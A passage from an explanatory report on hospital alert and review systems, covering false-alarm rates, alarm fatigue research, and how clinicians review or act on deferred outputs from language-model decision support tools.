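The last column is the number of unmatched alerts divided by the number of patient-days. For treatment needs, a run of repeated alerts counts as one. The middle row covers only 50 of the stays, and its figure assumes that those stays made up half the patient-days. Together, the three kinds of alert would produce about 1.8 false alerts per patient-day, or 36 a day on a 20-bed unit. COMPOSER-LLM's calculated rate is 0.2 per patient-day, but it screens for only one condition, in emergency patients.

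An alert counted as false if the record showed no matching event at the right time. ICUGuardian sent 128 treatment alerts for patients who never received the treatment during their stay. In 83 of these cases the patient had a relevant abnormality, such as low blood pressure, so a clinician might have found the alert useful. However, the researchers favoured stays that contained events, so precision would probably be lower on an ordinary unit, where events are rarer.

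Much of the precision came from a fixed rule that blocks an alert if the treatment is already under way, or if the system has already raised the problem and nothing has worsened. When the researchers replaced this rule with instructions to the language model on the 50 stays from one hospital, precision for single measurements fell from 72% to 22% and alerts rose from 76 to 237. However, the rule accounted for one of the 13 treatment needs that ICUGuardian missed. A disagreement trigger needs a similar rule, because an uncorrected note would otherwise conflict with the monitor again every hour.

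Three intensive care physicians also judged the timing of 46 alerts without knowing which times came from the system. They found the timing acceptable in 82.6% of their ratings, and the alerts came a median of 4.8 hours before treatment. But the researchers had paired each alert with a treatment the patient received, so this review can't show how clinicians would judge an alert for a patient who never needed treatment. Because the whole test used stored records, no clinician acted on an alert, and Yang and colleagues could not measure whether earlier warnings would have changed the patients' outcomes.

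## False alarms, review load and alert fatigue

Suppose a hospital screens 100,000 records for data that belong to another patient, and 1 record in 1,000 has such an error. Khan and Siddique's ECG screen caught 97.6% of complete mismatches at a false-positive rate of 5%. At those rates, it would flag about 98 of the 100 mislinked records and 4,995 correct ones. Staff would have to review 5,093 flags, and 1.9% of them would be actual errors.

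At a stricter threshold, with a false-positive rate of 1%, the screen caught 96.6% of mismatches. The hospital would then get about 1,096 flags, of which 8.8% would be real. Reviewing them at five minutes each would take 91 hours instead of 424. The looser threshold would find one more mislinked record, but it would take 333 more hours of staff time.

### How the base rate changes the result

The formula for positive predictive value is easier to apply when written as odds. If a share *p* of records is wrong, and the screen has sensitivity *s* and false-positive rate *f*, then

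odds that a flag is real = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [*s* / *f*].

At the 5% setting, *s*/*f* is about 19.5, so a flag multiplies the odds of an error by about 19.5, but only from 1:999 to about 1:51. At the 1% setting, *s*/*f* is about 97.

The table shows the flags per 100,000 records for several error rates.

| Mislinked records | Flags at 5% setting | Share real | Flags at 1% setting | Share real |
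|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 50 | 6,852 | 28.5% | 2,912 | 66.3% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 5,093 | 1.9% | 1,096 | 8.8% |
| 1 in 2,000 | 5,046 | 1.0% | 1,048 | 4.6% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 5,009 | 0.2% | 1,010 | 1.0% |

When errors are rare, the number of flags depends almost entirely on the false-positive rate. A hospital can therefore predict its review load without knowing how common errors are, but it can't tell from the load whether the screen is worth running. For that, staff have to investigate a sample of flags fully and count the real errors. At the looser setting, about 1 record in 20 would have to be wrong for half of the flags to be real. At the stricter setting, it would be about 1 in 100. These figures assume that real mix-ups are as easy to catch as the artificial ones in Khan and Siddique's test.

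### Checking every hour

A program that compares monitor data with the notes every hour makes 24 checks per patient per day. At a false-positive rate of 5%, it raises an average of 1.2 false flags per patient per day, or 24 a day on a 20-bed unit. At 1%, the unit would get about five a day. If the program checked every minute at the 5% rate, it would raise an average of 72 false flags per patient per day.

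For *n* independent comparisons, the chance of at least one false flag is

1 − (1 − *f*)ⁿ.

If hourly comparisons were independent, a patient's chance of at least one false flag in 24 hours would be 71% at a 5% false-flag rate per comparison and 21% at a 1% rate. In practice, the comparisons are correlated, because a misread note will produce the same false conflict at 14:00 and 15:00. This leaves the average number of false flags unchanged but concentrates them in fewer patients. Checking more vital signs adds chances for a false flag.

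The number of real problems does not grow with the number of checks. A monitor assigned to the wrong patient is one error whether the program checks it once or 24 times.

### Alarms in five intensive care units

Bedside staff already deal with many alarms. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) reports on every alarm from the monitors in five intensive care units in San Francisco over 31 days. The monitors produced 2,558,760 alarms for 461 patients. Most were silent messages on a screen, but 381,560 made a sound, which is 187 a day for each occupied bed, or about one every eight minutes.

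Four nurse scientists checked 12,671 alarms for six kinds of heart rhythm problem and found that 88.8% were false. One patient, whose heartbeats produced unusually small waves in six of the seven ECG leads, accounted for 45% of the alarms. Without this patient, at least about 80% of the alarms would still have been false.

Many true alarms needed no action either. Excluding one patient whose implanted device ended each episode, monitors produced 168 true alarms for ventricular tachycardia, but only 12 of the episodes lasted 30 seconds, the point at which guidelines recommend drug treatment. Poor settings also caused unnecessary alarms. One patient with atrial fibrillation had a heart rate of 130 to 135, just above the alarm limit of 130. Nobody raised the limit, and the monitor produced an average of 211 alarms an hour for six days.

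Drew and colleagues counted alarms and checked their accuracy but did not measure how nurses' responses changed, so their figures show conditions in which fatigue could develop but not how much occurred. They also describe a death in 2010 that investigators linked to alarm fatigue. The patient's monitor had repeatedly signalled a low heart rate before the heart stopped, and nobody working on the unit recalled hearing the alarms.

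### Fatigue, overload and poor alerts

A clinician may ignore a flag only because they are overloaded, and would have responded on a quieter day. A clinician with alert fatigue pays little attention even to a good flag on a quiet day. Ignoring a flag can also be reasonable when the flag is poor. With the ECG screen at its 5% setting, for example, someone who dismissed every flag unread would be right 98% of the time.

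The share of alerts that clinicians dismiss doesn't show whether they are correctly rejecting false alarms or have started to ignore alerts out of fatigue. A better test would measure how often they dismiss alerts known to be real, and whether they do so more often after a long run of false ones. A records office could run this test safely by adding artificial errors to its review queue.

Ancker, Edwards and colleagues (2017), in *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue*, tried to separate overload from desensitization, in which people respond less to an alert the longer they have been seeing it. They analysed about 1.27 million care reminders and 326,000 drug alerts sent to 112 primary care clinicians in and around New York City.

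Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder for each additional reminder per visit, and 10% less likely for each 5-percentage-point increase in the share of reminders that were repeats for the same patient in the same year. The number of patients or visits a clinician handled made no clear difference. The researchers also followed six new reminders and did not find the steady decline in responses that would be expected if clinicians were becoming desensitized. However, they cite an earlier study in which the response rate to alerts about a clinical trial fell from about 50% to 35% over 36 weeks.

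Low acceptance can cause repeated reminders as well as result from them, because a clinician who ignores a vaccine reminder may get it again at the patient's next visit. The study also compared different clinicians, not the same clinicians under lighter and heavier loads. It supports reducing repeats, but doesn't prove that fewer repeats would raise attention by the amounts above.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

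Recent interviews suggest why dismissal is a poor measure of alert fatigue. For *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, Newton, Bamgboje-Ayodele and colleagues (2026) interviewed 20 junior doctors in Australia between August 2024 and March 2025. Some had stopped noticing certain alerts, and some recognized an alert by its title or layout and closed it without reading further. Others found alerts tiring because they read them and had to work out what to do.

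Many of the doctors who closed familiar alerts quickly did not feel fatigued, and some said an alert they dismissed quickly had still been a useful prompt. Some became more careful after making a mistake, but they tended to go back to clicking through alerts. The interviews describe how fatigue feels and where it occurs, but they can't show how common it is. The researchers also did not compare the doctors' accounts with their actual responses to alerts.

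*Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, includes 48 studies that examined alerts from wearable monitors. Of these, 30 reported mostly negative effects, 14 positive and 4 mixed. In some hospitals, staff ignored alarms or switched them off. The count doesn't measure how large the effects were, but it suggests that adding continuous sensors to a ward often adds work.

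*Prospective evaluation of a large language model clinical decision support system* (2026), published in Nature Medicine in August, tested SHAKED, a program that gives doctors advice from several language models. According to Yesil (2026), in *Doctors Stop Using ED AI As Shifts Progress*, the trial followed 1,138 patients over four weeks in two parallel emergency department units, only one of which had the program. Expert reviewers found 99 of 100 sampled outputs appropriate, yet use of the program fell from 68% to 30% over the trial. Patients stayed an average of 4.9 hours in both units.

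Doctors also used the program less as their shifts went on. The odds that a doctor would open it fell by 28% with each additional hour, so a doctor with a 50% chance of using it at one point would have a 21% chance four hours later.

Yesil attributes this fall to fatigue, but the figures show only an association. Having fewer new patients or more unfinished work later in a shift could also explain it. Doctors had to open SHAKED themselves, so the trial did not measure how they responded to alerts. The result is still a reason to record response rates to a review trigger by hour of shift, and to keep measuring them after the first few weeks, because doctors' use of SHAKED declined even though its advice was good.

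None of these studies measured fatigue from flags about conflicts between sensor data and clinical notes. Nurses might ignore such flags less often than ordinary reminders, because a specific contradiction is often quick to check. But the flags might also be more tiring, because each one requires the nurse to go to the bedside and settle a disagreement.

### Matching the number of flags to the staff

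A hospital can begin with the number of cases its staff have time to review, and set the threshold to match. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, did this for wildlife photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. A model scores each photograph from 0 to 1 for the likelihood that it contains an animal, and a person checks those with scores between two limits, *θ*₁ and *θ*₂. The researchers chose the limits that would

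maximize the accuracy of the model and person together, subject to: share deferred ≤ *r*.

With *r* at 1%, people would check about 1,000 photographs a month instead of 109,000. The researchers estimated that this would take at most about three hours, compared with 302.

Suppose the records office has 40 hours to review flags from the 100,000 screened records. At five minutes per flag, staff can review 480. If about 95 of those are real errors, the false-positive rate has to be below 0.4%. That is stricter than any setting Khan and Siddique reported, so the hospital would have to measure how many errors the screen still catches at that rate.

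With a fixed threshold, the number of cases to review rises and falls from day to day. The hospital could instead cap the work by reviewing only the 50 highest-scoring cases each day, but then a day with 60 real errors would leave at least ten unreviewed. A cap is a poor rule at the bedside, where urgent cases need review even when the day's quota is full.

### Waiting for a conflict to last

Many alarms end before anyone could act on them. In one cardiac unit, Drew and colleagues counted 6,196 alarms for changes in the ST segment, a part of the ECG that can show reduced blood flow to the heart. Of these, 80% lasted less than 30 seconds, and a one-minute delay would have removed about 91%. The usual criterion for reduced blood flow requires the change to last at least a minute, so the delay would have suppressed few useful alarms.

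A program can also let concern build up over several readings. Subaharan, Venkatesan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Clinical Concern Trajectories in Language Model Agents*, tested this on synthetic patients on a surgical ward. In the simplest version, each hour's new risk value *r*ₜ changes a running value *z*ₜ only partly:

*z*ₜ = 0.3*r*ₜ + 0.7*z*ₜ₋₁.

Suppose a conflict score follows this rule and the system calls someone when the running value reaches 0.6. If the running value starts at 0, one reading with a score of 1 raises it to 0.3, and it falls again when the next reading is normal. If the score stays at 1, the running value rises to 0.51 and then 0.66, so the system calls on the third reading. With one reading a minute, the delay is two minutes. With hourly readings it is two hours, which is too long for a patient whose heart rate may have jumped to 140.

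In the researchers' tests, this smoothing cut the largest hourly jump in the overall concern score from 0.38 to 0.13 on average. They prefer a more complex version that adds momentum, although its largest jump averaged 0.22. No clinicians used the scores, so the tests do not show that a smoother score leads to better decisions.

Waiting suits a conflict with an hour-old note much better than it suits a possible cardiac arrest.

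### Grouping and ranking flags

When the same note keeps conflicting with the same measurement, the system can update one open flag instead of sending a new one each hour. Drew and colleagues similarly recommend that atrial fibrillation trigger an alarm only when it starts or stops. In one patient, persistent atrial fibrillation had set off 15,296 alarms. The results from Ancker and colleagues also support reducing repeated alerts.

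Grouping flags can hide a change in the patient's condition. If a nurse has explained a heart rate of 110, the system should raise a new flag if the rate then rises to 150 or if a second measurement, such as blood pressure, starts to conflict with the note. A simple rule is to reopen a group when a value worsens by a set amount or when the earlier explanation no longer fits.

A system can rank the remaining flags by expected harm, which is the probability that the problem is real multiplied by the harm if nobody acts. A 2% chance that an ECG belongs to someone else may deserve attention before a 30% chance of a mistyped temperature, if a surgeon is about to rely on the ECG. Harm is hard to estimate, however. The language model that Pugh and colleagues tested chose the expected severity only about a third of the time, so simple rules about pending operations, drug doses and unstable vital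 signs may be safer.

*Integrating clinical decision support systems, nursing vigilance, and physician prescribing patterns*, a review from July 2026, reports that three remedies for alert fatigue have proved feasible at single sites: sorting alerts into tiers of urgency, asking clinicians to give a reason when they override a serious alert, and having software learn which alerts each clinician tends to dismiss. Asking for a reason takes time on every override. Learning from dismissals carries a greater risk, because software trained on a tired clinician's dismissals may learn to hide alerts the clinician should have read.

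When flags are ranked, those at the bottom of the list may never reach a reviewer. Staff should check a random sample of these low-ranked flags for real problems.

### Sending suspected record errors to records staff

A nurse can compare a wristband with the name on a monitor, but doesn't need to spend an hour tracing the source of a misfiled ECG. Records staff can do that, and software can help. In setting up their study, Drew and colleagues could not rely on the patient numbers that staff had typed into the monitors, so they used the hospital's bed-transfer histories to establish which patient was in each bed at each time, then matched the monitor data to that patient.

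The same check could run before anyone receives a flag. If the monitor in bed 12 has one patient's number and the transfer history lists another patient there, the mismatch is direct evidence of a linkage error. If the two agree, a linkage error is less likely, although the transfer history may be wrong too. Drew and colleagues used the method to organize research data and did not report how many errors it found or how much time it saved.

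If a patient might be deteriorating, the bedside check still comes first, because records staff can't assess that. The system should also immediately warn the clinicians treating both patients. Otherwise, moving the flag out of the nurse's queue would reduce the nurse's workload but leave a doctor acting on the wrong ECG.

### Sparing half the cases from review

*Evidence sufficiency assessment enables cost-effective review allocation in on-premise clinical AI agents* (Qiu, Sun and colleagues, 2026) tests a way to choose which of a model's diagnoses a clinician should review. A small language model, Qwen3.5-4B, questions a simulated patient, orders tests and proposes a diagnosis. The system then hides the diagnosis and the reasoning behind it and prompts the same model to judge whether the collected evidence is enough to support a diagnosis.

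The model does not write an answer. The system reads the probabilities it assigns to five levels, from "Not sufficient at all" to "Fully sufficient", and corrects for the model's tendency to favour some levels even when it has no evidence. With the levels scored 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, and *q*ₖ as the corrected probability of level *k*, the final score is

Σ *q*ₖ × (score of level *k*).

The system accepts the diagnoses in the top-scoring half of cases and sends the rest to a clinician. On 551 cases of common acute illness, the model was right 84.0% of the time overall and 98.9% of the time in the accepted half. We calculate from the published rates that 85 of the model's 88 errors were in the half sent for review. Reviewers would therefore find an error in about 31% of their cases, compared with 16% if they reviewed cases at random. Repeating the whole consultation five times and looking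 for agreement gave the same accuracy in the accepted half, but took about five times as much computing.

The method did worse on other kinds of cases:

| Cases | Correct in the accepted half |
|---|---|
| Common acute illnesses | 98.9% |
| Acute abdominal pain | 96.7% |
| Mixed specialties | 55.5% |
| Liver cancer, full records | 98.9% |
| Liver cancer, radiologists' conclusions removed | 94.5% |
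| Liver cancer, no imaging reports | 84.6% |

Qiu and colleagues therefore add a test before a hospital lets the system accept any cases. The hospital tries the system on 120 to 300 of its own cases with known diagnoses and calculates a cautious lower estimate of the accuracy in the accepted half. If that estimate is at least 95%, the system can run as described. If not, the hospital tests the version with five consultations, and if that fails too, clinicians review every case. By our calculation, the test allows at most three errors in 150 accepted cases.

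In repeated simulations, the common acute illnesses nearly always passed with one consultation, and abdominal pain usually needed five. The mixed-specialty cases never passed, even when the researchers used a larger model and lowered the requirement to 90%.

The score measures whether there is enough evidence, not whether the evidence is consistent or the diagnosis correct. In one case, the model wrongly diagnosed biliary colic (pain from gallstones) in a patient whose gallbladder was inflamed. The evidence was good, so the case scored 0.853 and the system accepted the diagnosis. A record with a pulse of 48 in the note and 140 on the monitor might also look complete, but the study did not test such conflicts. A hospital would need a separate comparison of notes and sensor data to detect them.

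The researchers used stored records and did not measure how long clinicians took to review the remaining half of the cases. If those cases are harder, sparing clinicians 50% of reviews may save less than 50% of their review time.

*Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) also lets the model request missing information about the patient before passing the case to a clinician. For the disputed pulse, the system could ask the nurse for a new count, which takes a minute. If the count matches the monitor or the note, the system can give the reviewer a much narrower problem.

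### How people decide after a model defers

Estimates of what review can achieve often assume that clinicians decide a deferred case as well as they would without AI. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) tested this assumption with 259 clinicians in nine US states in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*. Each clinician read nine descriptions of hospital patients who had trouble breathing and decided, for each condition, whether to treat pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (a long-term lung disease). A patient could have any combination of the three.

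The clinicians worked on three cases without AI and then on six with it. One randomly chosen group saw all the model's predictions. For the other group, the system replaced every wrong prediction and a few correct ones with the message "the model defers to you". Predictions for the patient's other conditions stayed on the screen.

The table covers only the conditions for which the system would withhold the prediction.

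| | No AI | Prediction shown | Told that the model defers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Needed treatments missed | 31% | 41% | 42% |
| Unneeded treatments given | 40% | 55% | 41% |

Deferral removed nearly all the extra unneeded treatments, but clinicians missed as many needed treatments as when they saw the mostly wrong predictions. The difference in overall accuracy between deferral and no AI could be due to chance, but the rise in missed treatments was statistically significant.

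Some clinicians may have assumed that a condition was absent when the model gave no prediction for it, even though they had confirmed beforehand that a missing prediction did not mean this. The predictions still on the screen may also have drawn their attention to other conditions. Missed treatments rose by 13 percentage points among clinicians who had never used a decision support tool and by 2 points among those who had, but the study was too small to test that difference. The cases without AI always came first, so tiredness with the survey may also have contributed.

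Bondi and colleagues earlier found that a deferral message could help. They showed 198 members of the public 80 wildlife photographs that their model had deferred, and asked whether each contained an animal. People were right 58.4% of the time with no message and 61.9% of the time when told only that the model had deferred, perhaps because they looked more carefully. Seeing the model's prediction made them less accurate overall. On photographs the model had misclassified, accuracy was 41.9% when people saw only the prediction and 50.6% under the other conditions.

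The two studies differ in their tasks as well as their participants. In the photograph study, participants answered one question per image, so when the model deferred, they had no other model output to consider. The clinicians had several decisions to make and could still see some of the model's answers. A clinical system that withholds one prediction but still displays the others is closer to the clinicians' study, so its designers should expect some missed treatments.

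A conflict trigger's message can also include the reason for deferring. "The note gives a pulse of 48 and the monitor shows 140" shows the clinician what to check, unlike "the model defers to you." Neither study tested messages that give a reason, so a hospital should compare messages with and without one before assuming that a reason solves the problem. Qiu and colleagues recommend showing reviewers the evidence and hiding the model's diagnosis by default, which fits the results of both studies.

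The system catches fewer problems when reviewers miss some of those the trigger flags. If a trigger flags 90% of real problems and reviewers recognize 69% of those, the system catches 62% of all real problems. If reviewers recognize only 58%, it catches 52%. These reviewer rates correspond to the missed treatments in Jabbour and colleagues' study and may not apply to other tasks, but the calculation shows why a hospital has to test the trigger and the reviewers together.

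### When nobody answers

A flag can also fail because no one responds to it. Subaharan and colleagues cite research on continuous monitoring in surgical wards that found a median time of more than 100 minutes to acknowledge an alert. They also cite a ward system that sent only 0.4 alerts per clinician per shift, and clinicians acted on 88% of the accurate ones. The two systems differ in too many ways to attribute the second system's response rate to its low number of alerts, but the delays in the first show that designers can't assume clinicians will respond quickly.

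The system needs a rule for when a flag counts as answered. Opening a flag or clicking "acknowledge" shows only that someone has seen it, and the doctors in Newton and colleagues' interviews described clicking through alerts automatically. A flag for possible deterioration should stay active until someone records a new observation or a decision about the patient.

Suppose the system flags the disputed heart rate to the patient's nurse at 14:40. If the nurse has not accepted the flag by 14:45, the system could call the nurse in charge, and at 14:50 the doctor on duty or the hospital's emergency team. If the patient's blood pressure falls in the meantime, the system should call the doctor or emergency team immediately. These times are examples, and a hospital would have to set its own and test them during nights and busy shifts. A suspected filing error in an old record can wait until the records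 office opens, unless someone is about to use the record for treatment.

If nobody answers a flag within the time limit, the system must not treat the silence as approval. It should not release a reassuring score or assume the sensor is correct. If one of the conflicting sources indicates danger, that warning should stay visible, with the conflict marked as unresolved. If new readings remove the conflict, the system can close the flag, but it should record that nobody answered.

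Unanswered flags also show when a hospital has set its threshold too low for its staff to keep up. If a unit receives 30 flags a day and can review 24, it will have 42 waiting after a week. Sending staff reminders about those 42 would only add to their workload. The hospital has to add reviewers or reduce the number of flags, and until it does, it should not rely on human review as a safeguard for that unit.
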